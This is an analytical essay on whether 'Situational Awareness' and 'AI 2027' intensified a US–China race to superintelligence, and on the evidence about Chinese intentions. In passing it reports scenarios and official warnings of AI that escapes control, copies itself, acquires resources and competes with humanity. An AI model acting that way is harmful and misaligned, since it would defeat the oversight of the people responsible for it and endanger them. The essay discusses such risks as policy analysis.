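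The "missile gap" is closer to what the critics describe. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND and advised on nuclear policy. He recalled that his colleagues thought they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". They feared that the Soviets could blackmail the world or even launch a successful first strike. By some estimates, the Soviet Union would deploy hundreds of missiles within a few years. Satellite photographs had shown by late 1961 that it had very few, and later accounts put the number at about four.

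The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s. The Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and then built so many at home that by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The order of events, from false belief to American build-up to Soviet response, fits the loop.

The US–Soviet arms race was already more than a decade old when Americans began to fear a missile gap, so that fear could have intensified the race but not started it. American alarmists also had help from Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted publicly that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. China's leaders have made no comparable boast about superintelligence.

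The two cases also differ in how easily anyone could correct the mistake. Satellites could photograph launch sites, and the missile gap disappeared from official estimates within about four years of Sputnik. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measures of its abilities are imprecise. This is only partly true of Chinese AI, because several of China's leading companies publish their models, which anyone can test. A secret state project would be far harder to assess, and testing published models can't show whether Beijing intends to start one.

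## The authors' reply that the race had already begun

On the day his essay came out in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner discussed the danger of alerting Beijing in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked how American laboratories could keep their secrets. Aschenbrenner answered that they couldn't yet stop ordinary industrial spying, and that if they could, he probably wouldn't have raised the subject, because he "wouldn't want to wake up the CCP more". He accepted, then, that public talk of superintelligence might alert China, but judged that leaving the laboratories unguarded was worse.

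This is more candid than much of the defence of "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027". That defence usually consists of four claims: the race predates the texts, a forecast is not a recommendation, a danger must be described before anyone can avert it, and silence would have left the subject to people who want to race. Not every author has made all four claims, and some hold up much better than others.

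### What had begun by June 2024

| Date | Event | What the contest was about |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Industry, public services and defence |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter voices concern about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race" | AGI, between developers |
| March 2021 | The US National Security Commission on AI warns that China could overtake the United States within a decade | Defence, intelligence, research funding and chips |
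| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Chips and military AI |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and Microsoft, Google and Anthropic bring out chatbots of their own | Products and models, between companies |
| October 2023 | Washington tightens the chip controls | Chips and military AI |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes "Situational Awareness" | Superintelligence, between states |

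The Chinese plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, when its core AI industry would be worth more than a trillion yuan. The American commission, under the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted Congress to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted American chips to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. In September 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said this kind of fixed margin was no longer enough, and that in some technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The export controls followed three weeks later, and ChatGPT came out almost eight weeks after that.

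The rivalry between Washington and Beijing over AI predates "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027", so Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo could not have started it. Even the argument that America had to build AGI because of China seems to be older than the essays, since Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly pitched American officials on the subject in 2017.

The evidence of a race between companies is just as clear. When Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters that "the race starts today". Aschenbrenner described the result to Patel as a "crazy scramble", in which Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres had grown from a few billion dollars to about 25 billion within a year. He added that this was in some sense just a continuation of the long growth in computing power on which he bases his forecast.

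Some of the critics had described this race themselves. In March 2023, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter that described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asked them to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Tegmark and others object to the claim that the race is between two countries and that one of them has to win, rather than to the word "race" itself.

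### A race between companies is not a race between states

None of the dates before June 2024 marks a decision by either government to build superintelligence. The companies were competing for customers, researchers and investors, and several openly wanted to reach AGI, but the leading American laboratories were mostly trying to beat each other. The two governments were competing over who could make and buy advanced chips, partly because of AI's potential military uses. A government can want advanced chips and military AI without believing that superintelligence is possible. In May 2024, three weeks before the essay came out, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI, which is hard to imagine if both governments thought they were months into a contest for permanent dominance.

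Aschenbrenner told Patel that the Chinese Communist Party and the American security establishment had not yet realised that superintelligence would decide national power, "but they will." He found it stressful that only a few hundred people seemed to be paying attention. In his chapter summaries for the essay, Aschenbrenner (2024) describes a "race to AGI" in which the survival of the free world is at stake, and also says the American government will at some point "wake from its slumber". If both statements are true, companies were already racing in 2024, but a race between states was still a forecast.

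The reply that the race had already begun fits badly with what the forecasters it is meant to defend wrote. If Washington had already been racing to superintelligence, Aschenbrenner would have had no reason to urge it to start. AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors published ten months later, has China commit to the race only in mid-2026.

A better version of the reply is that the race between states was coming whether anyone wrote about it or not. Aschenbrenner argued this to Patel by comparing AI to the pandemic. In February 2020, infections were visibly rising and most people carried on as normal. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had spent more than 10 per cent of GDP. Aschenbrenner had expected the virus to spread, but he hadn't expected society to react so strongly, and he did not want to make the same mistake with AI. He thought the world would go through "a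 few more 2023s", each with a new generation of models that convinced more people, until the US and Chinese security services took over. On this account, governments would respond to advances in the models, and an essay could at most make them respond a little earlier.

Patel doubted that Xi Jinping would look at GPT-4's score on a test and demand a response. To join the race in earnest, China would have to divert electricity and industry into data centres on a national scale, and Patel wondered why an improved office assistant would persuade a 60-year-old official to do that. He saw obstacles in America too, where a national project would raise energy prices, threaten jobs and help big technology companies.

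The chip controls are some evidence for Aschenbrenner, since they show that the American government was willing to act on what a technology might do for a rival's army years later. But the list of events before June 2024 can't settle what would have happened without the essays. It shows that the two governments were rivals who took AI seriously, and it would have looked much the same if neither was ever going to pursue superintelligence.

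### What a text can add to an existing race

A reader defending "AI 2027" in an online argument in 2025 wrote that the scenario had not invented the AI race, and that the American policy community had been preoccupied with beating China for more than a decade. But the reader added that policymakers usually thought of AI as a "normal technology", in which America should lead as it should in drones, and did not have a race to superintelligence in mind.

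The reader meant this as a defence, and it does answer the charge of inventing the race. It also shows how a text could intensify a race that already existed. A government that thinks it is competing over something like drones can tolerate being second for a few years. If it comes to believe that second place means permanent subjection, it can't tolerate that and, as in the assurance game, will race on a much weaker suspicion of its rival. Officials already knew that China was a competitor, so an essay telling them this would have changed the contest far less than one that persuaded them defeat would be permanent.

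For that reason, the 2017 plan and the 2022 controls narrow the criticism, but they do not prove that nobody made matters worse. A critic has to show that officials wanted something after reading about superintelligence that they had not wanted before, and the evidence would be in what they said and funded from mid-2024 onward.

### Forecasting without recommending

Kokotajlo and his co-authors anticipated the accusation in a note to "AI 2027". They write that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They "emphatically" deny doing this and add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". There is no good reason to doubt them, since Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over its approach to safety. But their denial is about motives, and a forecast can bring about what it predicts even if the forecaster doesn't want it to.

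Aschenbrenner's version of this defence is weaker because he mixes forecast with advice, both in the essay and in his interview with Patel. Patel asked him why anyone should start from the aim of beating China when all of humanity was about to develop superintelligence, and why the United States shouldn't first approach China cooperatively. Aschenbrenner replied that much of the series was "primarily descriptive" and that in an ideal world everyone would cooperate. A few minutes later, he was explaining what "we should do" and repeating the essay's advice to secure a clear lead before offering China a deal. He seems to have been sincere both times. He said he had "very mixed feelings" about a government project and would rather use superintelligence to cure diseases.

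He also recognised the problem when other people caused it. In the same interview, he said he had heard from several people that OpenAI's leaders had once considered funding AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He admitted that he had not seen the memo. It bothered him that anyone would play governments off against one another by telling each that China would do it otherwise. His critics would say that his essay has much the same effect on readers in Washington, though he was not asking them for money to build AGI.

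In 2025, a critic who writes as SE Gyges argued that "AI 2027" reads like a pitch for OpenAI or a company like it, and that well-meaning people can be so immersed in such stories that they can't see past them. A reader who signs as S.K. replied by citing the authors' note and Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI. Gyges answered that leaving OpenAI over safety shows that someone disagreed with the company about something important, but not that they dropped its other assumptions. Gyges added that people broadly took the scenario as a recommendation, whatever the authors intended, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI.

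Gyges's main evidence was an interview that JD Vance gave to the columnist Ross Douthat. The vice president indicated that he had read "AI 2027". Asked whether the government could pause if AI began to escape control, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Gyges took this as proof that the scenario had failed to make a pause thinkable. The reader who had pointed out that the AI race was older than the scenario counted it as a success, because Vance came from a political world devoted to beating China and still hadn't dismissed the idea outright. Gyges answered that if the choice is between pausing and beating China, the pause will lose "100 times out of 100". Vance's remark is too short to settle the disagreement, and it doesn't show what he would have said if he had never read the scenario.

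Gyges had a better argument about the plot. In both endings, the Chinese AI has goals of its own and only the American one can turn out obedient, so safety and an American victory are the same outcome. S.K. replied that the outcome depends on whether an American committee slows down, and that everyone dies in the ending where it races. Both descriptions are accurate. A reader can finish "AI 2027" convinced both that racing is deadly and that no Chinese system could ever be trusted, and the second belief makes it harder to act on the first.

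S.K. also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the scenario shows "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists", not what a competent one would do. This disclaimer is more useful than the one in the note because it identifies which part of the story readers should reject. But S.K. conceded that if readers had finished the scenario worrying mainly about competition with China, Kokotajlo's mission had "mostly failed".

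### Whether describing the danger helps to avert it

Saffron Huang, a researcher on the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, raised a different objection in April 2025, writing that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Huang for the publication Reboot, Jessica quoted the post and asked her to explain it. Huang objected that the authors' credentials and the amount of detail they gave would make the scenario look practically inevitable, especially to people who had never thought much about AI. The authors had put their hope of being wrong in a footnote and had done little to point out where somebody could still change the outcome.

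Huang argues that people who think an outcome is settled stop trying to prevent it, which makes it more likely. This effect does not depend on officials in Beijing. She knew of one case, a friend in AI safety who found the scenario depressing and felt discouraged.

Kokotajlo replied to her online, and Huang summarised his answer on the podcast. By her account, he said that the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but did not expect to have that much influence. They would later publish a positive vision and recommendations, which would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also assumed that there were no adults in the room, so he preferred a broad public conversation to asking a handful of powerful people to pull strings.

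Huang thought this reasonable, but she suspected that he underrated his influence and asked why the team had not waited to publish everything together. Within weeks, the AI 2027 team reported almost a million visitors to its website and talks at Harvard and OpenAI, which supported her suspicion about his influence. The team took much longer to publish its recommendations, eventually setting out its preferred course in "AI 2040: Plan A".

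Kokotajlo's two main points are also in tension. If the scenario was too minor to bring about a race, it was probably too minor to prevent one, because anything that could move enough people to prevent a race could also move them in the wrong direction. He could still answer that ordinary readers would react with alarm at the companies while officials would hardly notice the scenario, but a vice president did read it.

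Kokotajlo wants a forecast that prevents what it predicts, which Merton called a "suicidal" prophecy. Jessica sensibly suggested that this works best when a reader's natural response to the forecast also prevents the outcome, as when somebody frightened by "AI 2027" writes to a member of Congress. It can also go wrong, as in the theory, which Jessica admitted nobody can confirm, that forecasts of an easy win for Hillary Clinton in 2016 kept some of her supporters at home. The natural response to "AI 2027" depends on the reader. An ordinary citizen may want the companies stopped, while an official whose job is to compete with China may want them to hurry.

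The scenario's form, a single chain of events, makes the problem worse. Jessica compared it to the chains she built in school debates, where research supported every link and the conclusion was that failing to pass some law would kill everyone. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Readers who see only one path will tend to think it is far more likely than that.

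The AI 2027 team acknowledged something similar when a reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The team replied that if a crash, a war and serious unrest each had a 30 per cent chance, each would be too unlikely to appear in a story made of likely events, yet at least one would probably happen. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66 per cent. A story built from the most likely next steps will therefore leave out most events that could interrupt a race, even if its authors know that an interruption is likely.

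Yitzi's scenario is also evidence against Huang, because Yitzi responded to the forecast by imagining a different future instead of giving up. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Max Harms praised the forecast and wrote that he had been telling lots of people to read it. But MIRI has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, so Harms hardly needed persuading. One discouraged friend and two energetic readers are weak evidence. Huang is more convincing when she says that *AI 2027* gives most readers nothing to do, since humanity's survival depends on whether an oversight committee votes six to four or four to six.

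In its round-up of criticism, the AI 2027 team responded to objections about timelines, tariffs, research bottlenecks and public opinion, but not to Huang's objection or the charge of self-fulfilment. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, lists the round-up among the posts he wrote or co-wrote. The answer Huang reported is Kokotajlo's own, not Alexander's.

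### Whether silence would have been better

The remaining defence is that if people worried about AI had said nothing, only those who favoured racing would have spoken. Kokotajlo came close to making this argument when he told Huang that there were no adults in the room. The record from before 2024 partly supports him, since a national commission and at least one laboratory had been talking to Washington about AI and China for years, and they would not have stopped if safety researchers had kept quiet.

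Aschenbrenner can't use this defence, because he wants America to win. He also told Patel approvingly how Leo Szilard and George Pegram persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists, who had an incorrect measurement, turned to heavy water instead and fell behind. Aschenbrenner concluded that AI laboratories should keep their algorithms secret in the same way.

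In his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner separates how to build superintelligence, which he would keep secret, from why it matters, which he published. But by his own account China was not yet trying very hard, and learning why superintelligence matters would make it try harder. Szilard kept quiet even about why fission mattered, since the letter he drafted for Einstein was private. Secrecy can also alert a rival, as it alerted Flyorov in the Soviet Union. Even so, Aschenbrenner could have made his case to officials privately, and the only reason he gave Patel for publishing it instead was that the laboratories' security was terrible.

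The defence works best against critics who think the authors should have kept quiet, but few critics think that. Huang wanted the same research with the decision points marked. Gyges listed positions that would have been a real break with OpenAI, such as a ban on arms contracts for AI companies or development under an international consortium. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute had already warned of a dangerous race and of losing control without casting China as the opponent, so safety researchers could evidently speak up without telling a story about two superpowers. Kokotajlo's team might fairly reply that a scenario without China would have been less accurate, but that depends on whether their forecast of China was any good.

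### What accurate capability forecasts can't show

People took "AI 2027" so seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster. Jessica recalled talking to somebody who thought its authors deserved attention because they were "superforecasters" who had been right about so much before. She expected that if a predicted event didn't happen on time, they would say the general trend was still consistent.

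In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and reported a shortfall. Progress on the measures it could quantify had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

Two of the authors' predictions show how far progress fell short of the forecast. They expected AI agents to score 65 per cent by mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which the best agent at the time of writing scored 38. The top score in early August was about 60, a gain of about 22 points rather than the expected 27. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they forecast 85 per cent, and the best reported score that summer was around 75. Both forecasts were still fairly accurate, although Huang thought the scenario was too much like science fiction to convince ordinary readers.

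If progress continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. These dates are only illustrative, because the grading covered a single year and progress in the scenario speeds up sharply once AI does the research.

A good record of forecasting AI test scores suggests that a forecaster is careful, but it is a weak reason to trust their predictions about whether Beijing will nationalise its laboratories or steal an American model. The authors could forecast test scores by extending trends with years of data behind them. They had no such data for Chinese decisions about superintelligence, which a few people will make in private, perhaps only once.

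Informed readers treated whether China would race and who would lead as separate questions. Harms thought the scenario was right to emphasise AI that improves AI, but he doubted that China would clearly be falling behind or would "wake up" to a need to catch up. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought AI 2027 underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. The AI 2027 team promised to make its case for an American lead in more detail. Alexander lists the resulting post, "Why America Wins", among those he worked on, and says it explains why the team expects America to stay ahead in the near future. That forecast could be correct even if the Chinese government never entered a race.

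The bets show the same imbalance. The AI 2027 team invited sceptics to bet against it and soon confirmed two bets, one on whether a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028 and one on whether the scenario would prove as accurate as an older forecast by Kokotajlo. Neither bet separately tests the scenario's account of China. The team complained that most of the offers it received depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and asked for bets on something else.

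Even the capability forecasts may have been partly self-fulfilling. Huang compared them to venture capital, where investors fund a product because of the hype around it, and the money then helps it win. Predictions of imminent AGI may have attracted some of the investment that made the models better. This effect can't explain much of the accuracy of "AI 2027", which came out more than two years after the spending began to soar and was graded on the nine months after its publication.

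## Whether China was racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on the dangers of race talk, returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay that circulated in 2025 and became a book chapter in 2026. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo were forecasting a race that China had not entered.

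Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote his reasoning at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. He says a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He finds that the stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe AI or the competition over it. He writes that a race to AGI does exist, but mostly between American companies.

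Ó hÉigeartaigh could be right that Americans are the ones telling the story of a race even if China were racing, since they would also be the ones describing a Chinese programme that Beijing had decided to hide. To show that China isn't racing, a critic needs evidence of what the Chinese government and Chinese companies are doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh gives one reason why that evidence is hard to interpret. Officials who consider superintelligence a fantasy will still want their country ahead in an important technology, and they may take some of the same steps as officials who believe in it, such as building a new chip factory.

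Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view and collects much of the Chinese evidence, but its conclusion is hardly independent of his. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with him and Transformer's editor. The documents it cites and the specialists it interviews still deserve attention.

### What a state race would look like

In a state race, unlike a race between companies, the government itself would decide to reach AGI or superintelligence before its rival and organise the country's resources to do so. Five signs would point to such a decision: a goal stated in official documents, computing power concentrated in a few very large clusters, spending comparable to the rival's, secrecy about methods and models, and state direction of the laboratories.

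The Manhattan Project had the equivalent of the last four, but the United States said nothing publicly about its goal until it had used the bomb. Public documents are therefore weaker evidence than equipment and spending, which are harder to hide.

In April 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published *An anon asks the question*, which went through most of these signs in a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. The debate covered only what China was trying to do, not whether it could succeed.

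### Official goals and the word for AGI

China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread a technology across many industries, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* identifies this large-scale adoption as the main difference between China's approach and those of Europe and the United States. Xi Jinping also emphasized practical uses of AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The official account, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites in translation, has a headline telling officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

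The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which means AGI or something like it. Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach. That is a reasonable reading, since a government that had decided to win a race would probably make a firmer commitment. Still, the phrase goes a little further than anything in AI+.

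Much depends on how one translates the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It can mean AGI in Silicon Valley's sense, but more literally it means "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. The Politburo first used the term in spring 2023, when everyone was talking about ChatGPT, and ChinaTalk's Believer thinks the leaders must have had human-level AI in mind. The Skeptic points to an article published a couple of months later in the Party newspaper, People's Daily. It referred to the Politburo meeting, contrasted specialised AI with general-purpose AI, and said the latter was still in its early stages. Party media often explain policy announcements this way, so the article is better evidence of what the leaders meant than a dictionary definition.

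But Chinese founders use the same term, and some of them clearly mean human-level AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, describes AGI as a goal shared by the national government, DeepSeek, and other companies and institutes. It treats DeepSeek's rise as confirmation that the two countries are racing. Readers will find this view natural if they translate every official use of the term as "AGI", and will side with the Skeptic if they translate it as "general-purpose AI".

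A government can want AGI eventually without rushing to build it. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. It reports that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate.

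Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest between great powers, so critics overstate their case if they say that only Americans talk this way. In People's Daily in February 2025, Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, called it a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. He also wrote that the field was passing from weak AI to strong AI. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. Both men could be describing a race for technological leadership that does not involve superintelligence.

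### Computing power and money

After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects it described were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. That is about a hundredth the size of the 100,000-chip clusters in the United States.

ChinaTalk's Believer blames American export controls for the difference and says China would build such clusters if it had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across small sites and left many underused. The scattering is the best argument in the debate, because a government that is short of chips and determined to race has an especially good reason to put its chips in one place. A year later,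 Transformer still found no concerted government move to centralise computing power.

China's spending on AI is large by most standards but small next to America's. The comparisons below come from ChinaTalk, Transformer and Business Day's *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026).

| Chinese effort | American comparison |
|---|---|
| Alibaba: $52.4 billion on cloud and AI hardware over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year | Capital spending in 2024: Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion |
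| Bank of China: $140 billion for the AI industry over five years, or $28 billion a year | Stargate, a data-centre venture for OpenAI: an intended $100 billion a year |
| Zhipu, a leading start-up: about $2 billion raised | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |
| Alibaba: more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2032 | SpaceX: about 1.4 gigawatts in mid-2026, with a target of more than 10 in 2027 |

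According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026. That is more than twelve times what Alibaba planned to spend over three years. Alibaba's plan was the largest such investment any private Chinese company had announced.

The Bank of China programme is the strongest financial evidence for the Believer's case. Amadori and colleagues describe it as a government investment in AI and robotics, while ChinaTalk, in more detail, describes a state-owned bank offering equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. At the launch in January 2025, the bank's chairman called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security" and named computing centres as a priority. Every major ministry and the head of Zhipu attended. But the money is also for robotics, drones and other low-flying aircraft,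 biomanufacturing and new materials. The Skeptic adds that state banks avoid risk and their loan officers want to be repaid, so they are unlikely to back a superintelligence project.

These figures are better evidence about Chinese companies than about the government's intentions. Private firms and their investors are paying for most of the American build-out too, so by this test Washington isn't running a state race either. Government spending on chips is also ambiguous evidence. The third round of China's national semiconductor fund came to $47 billion, which the Believer sees as a full commitment. The Skeptic replies that ordinary economic and military concerns would justify the same sum.

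### Secrecy and control of the laboratories

A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would probably not let its companies give away their best models. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. Moonshot says it is the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

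A company that is behind may release its models openly because free models attract users it could not have charged much and put pressure on American prices. It could stop releasing them once it caught up. Open release is therefore good evidence that the Chinese state isn't guarding these models as strategic weapons now, but weaker evidence about what it would do if a Chinese company took the lead.

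Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese authorities have warned the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, where they might be pressured to reveal confidential information or detained as bargaining chips. A government preparing for a secret race would give this warning, but so would one that was worried about trade secrets and remembered the 2018 arrest of a Huawei executive in Canada.

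The state has power over the laboratories but has often used it to slow them down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public. The Skeptic says licensing still took some companies several months in 2025. The Skeptic also gives little weight to the meetings that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had with Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025. The government's work report that spring promised more use of large models, along with phones and computers that run AI, a modest result if Liang had been asking for help to build AGI.

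Zhipu has taken money from several state-led funds, which gives officials some influence over it. But Zhipu and a rival, MiniMax, also raised more than $1 billion together by selling shares in Hong Kong. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a further listing in mainland China on pursuing AGI. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, asks the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and treat small firms more like big ones. He would have little reason to ask for that if Zhipu were a state project with first claim on the country's chips.

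### Reasons for running a different race

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He thinks AI+ fits how officials imagined the technology six years earlier. Graham Webster of Stanford also sees a cultural difference. Americans often describe AGI as a single laboratory's heroic achievement that begins a new era, and he doesn't find that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

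Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, gave more weight to circumstances when he testified to a House committee in April 2026. He said China was running several AI races at once, in efficient models, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to industry's limited access to capital and large-scale computing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly argues that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so they would be unwise to bet everything on scale. In Ng's view, spreading AI through industry makes better use of the country's factories, specialised data and large supply of mid-level talent.

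These arguments lead to different predictions if the constraints ease. If Sheehan and Webster are right, Chinese leaders would keep treating AI as a tool for development even with plenty of chips, while Chan's and Ng's reasons would weaken as chips became easier to get. Alibaba provides a small early test. In September 2026 it announced what it called China's most powerful AI chip, three times as fast as its predecessor, and said it would train a model with five to ten trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion in its largest model at the time. So at least one big Chinese company pursues scale when it can, though its plans don't show what the Party would do.

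Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern about China in particular around 2021 and 2022. American policymakers feared that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain what he calls "unspecified advantages". He is right that the advantages need specifying. But his account, like Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about who promotes the narrative, explains how Americans came to believe in the race. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because they could have reached a correct belief carelessly.

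The distinction between AGI and practical applications is also less clear in China than it looks from California. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* credits China with the lead in this kind of physical AI. The Skeptic counts robotics funding as evidence against a race to AGI, but someone who agrees with Zhu would see robotics as the most direct route to AGI. China might therefore be pursuing AGI by a different method, but that would be a long research programme, unlike the two- or three-year sprint in the American forecasts.

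### Executives who say they want superintelligence

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie has spoken of researching superintelligence with the aim of leading the world. In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was the company's ultimate goal. He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a technology able to do most human work would create the largest industry ever.

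Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report on the first Chinese talk of superintelligence and the attention it was getting in the United States. A few weeks before that report, Wu had told Alibaba's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that AI would go on to superintelligence. At the 2026 conference, according to Business Day, he predicted that machines would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much thinking as all of humanity.

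Chinese laboratories have also begun to discuss using AI to improve AI, the mechanism behind Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving systems. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement a very plain idea.

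These statements refute the strongest version of the critique, which holds that only Americans are obsessed with superintelligence, but they don't show that the Party has adopted it as a goal. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has the same commercial reason as his American counterparts to promise almost limitless demand for it. Other executives were more doubtful. Baidu's Robin Li said the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to reach it.

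Chinese laboratory leaders don't talk as if they expect to win a race soon, either. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that at a Beijing summit, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. Tang Jie thought the gap might be widening, but Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought catching up in three to five years was realistic. If these estimates are honest, a Chinese bid for superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 would probably fail. That might deter the government from trying, or convince it that companies can't do the job alone.

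Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones. They have been climbing global rankings, and researchers at leading laboratories told Mint that the gap is "months or more". Aschenbrenner would call that dangerously close. It is a reason for Americans not to assume a comfortable lead, but a company can stay a few months behind by copying and refining what others have shown to be possible, without planning to reach superintelligence first.

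Official Chinese discussion of superintelligence has so far been mostly about its dangers. In 2025, China's internet regulator warned of sudden leaps in intelligence that could lead AI to acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

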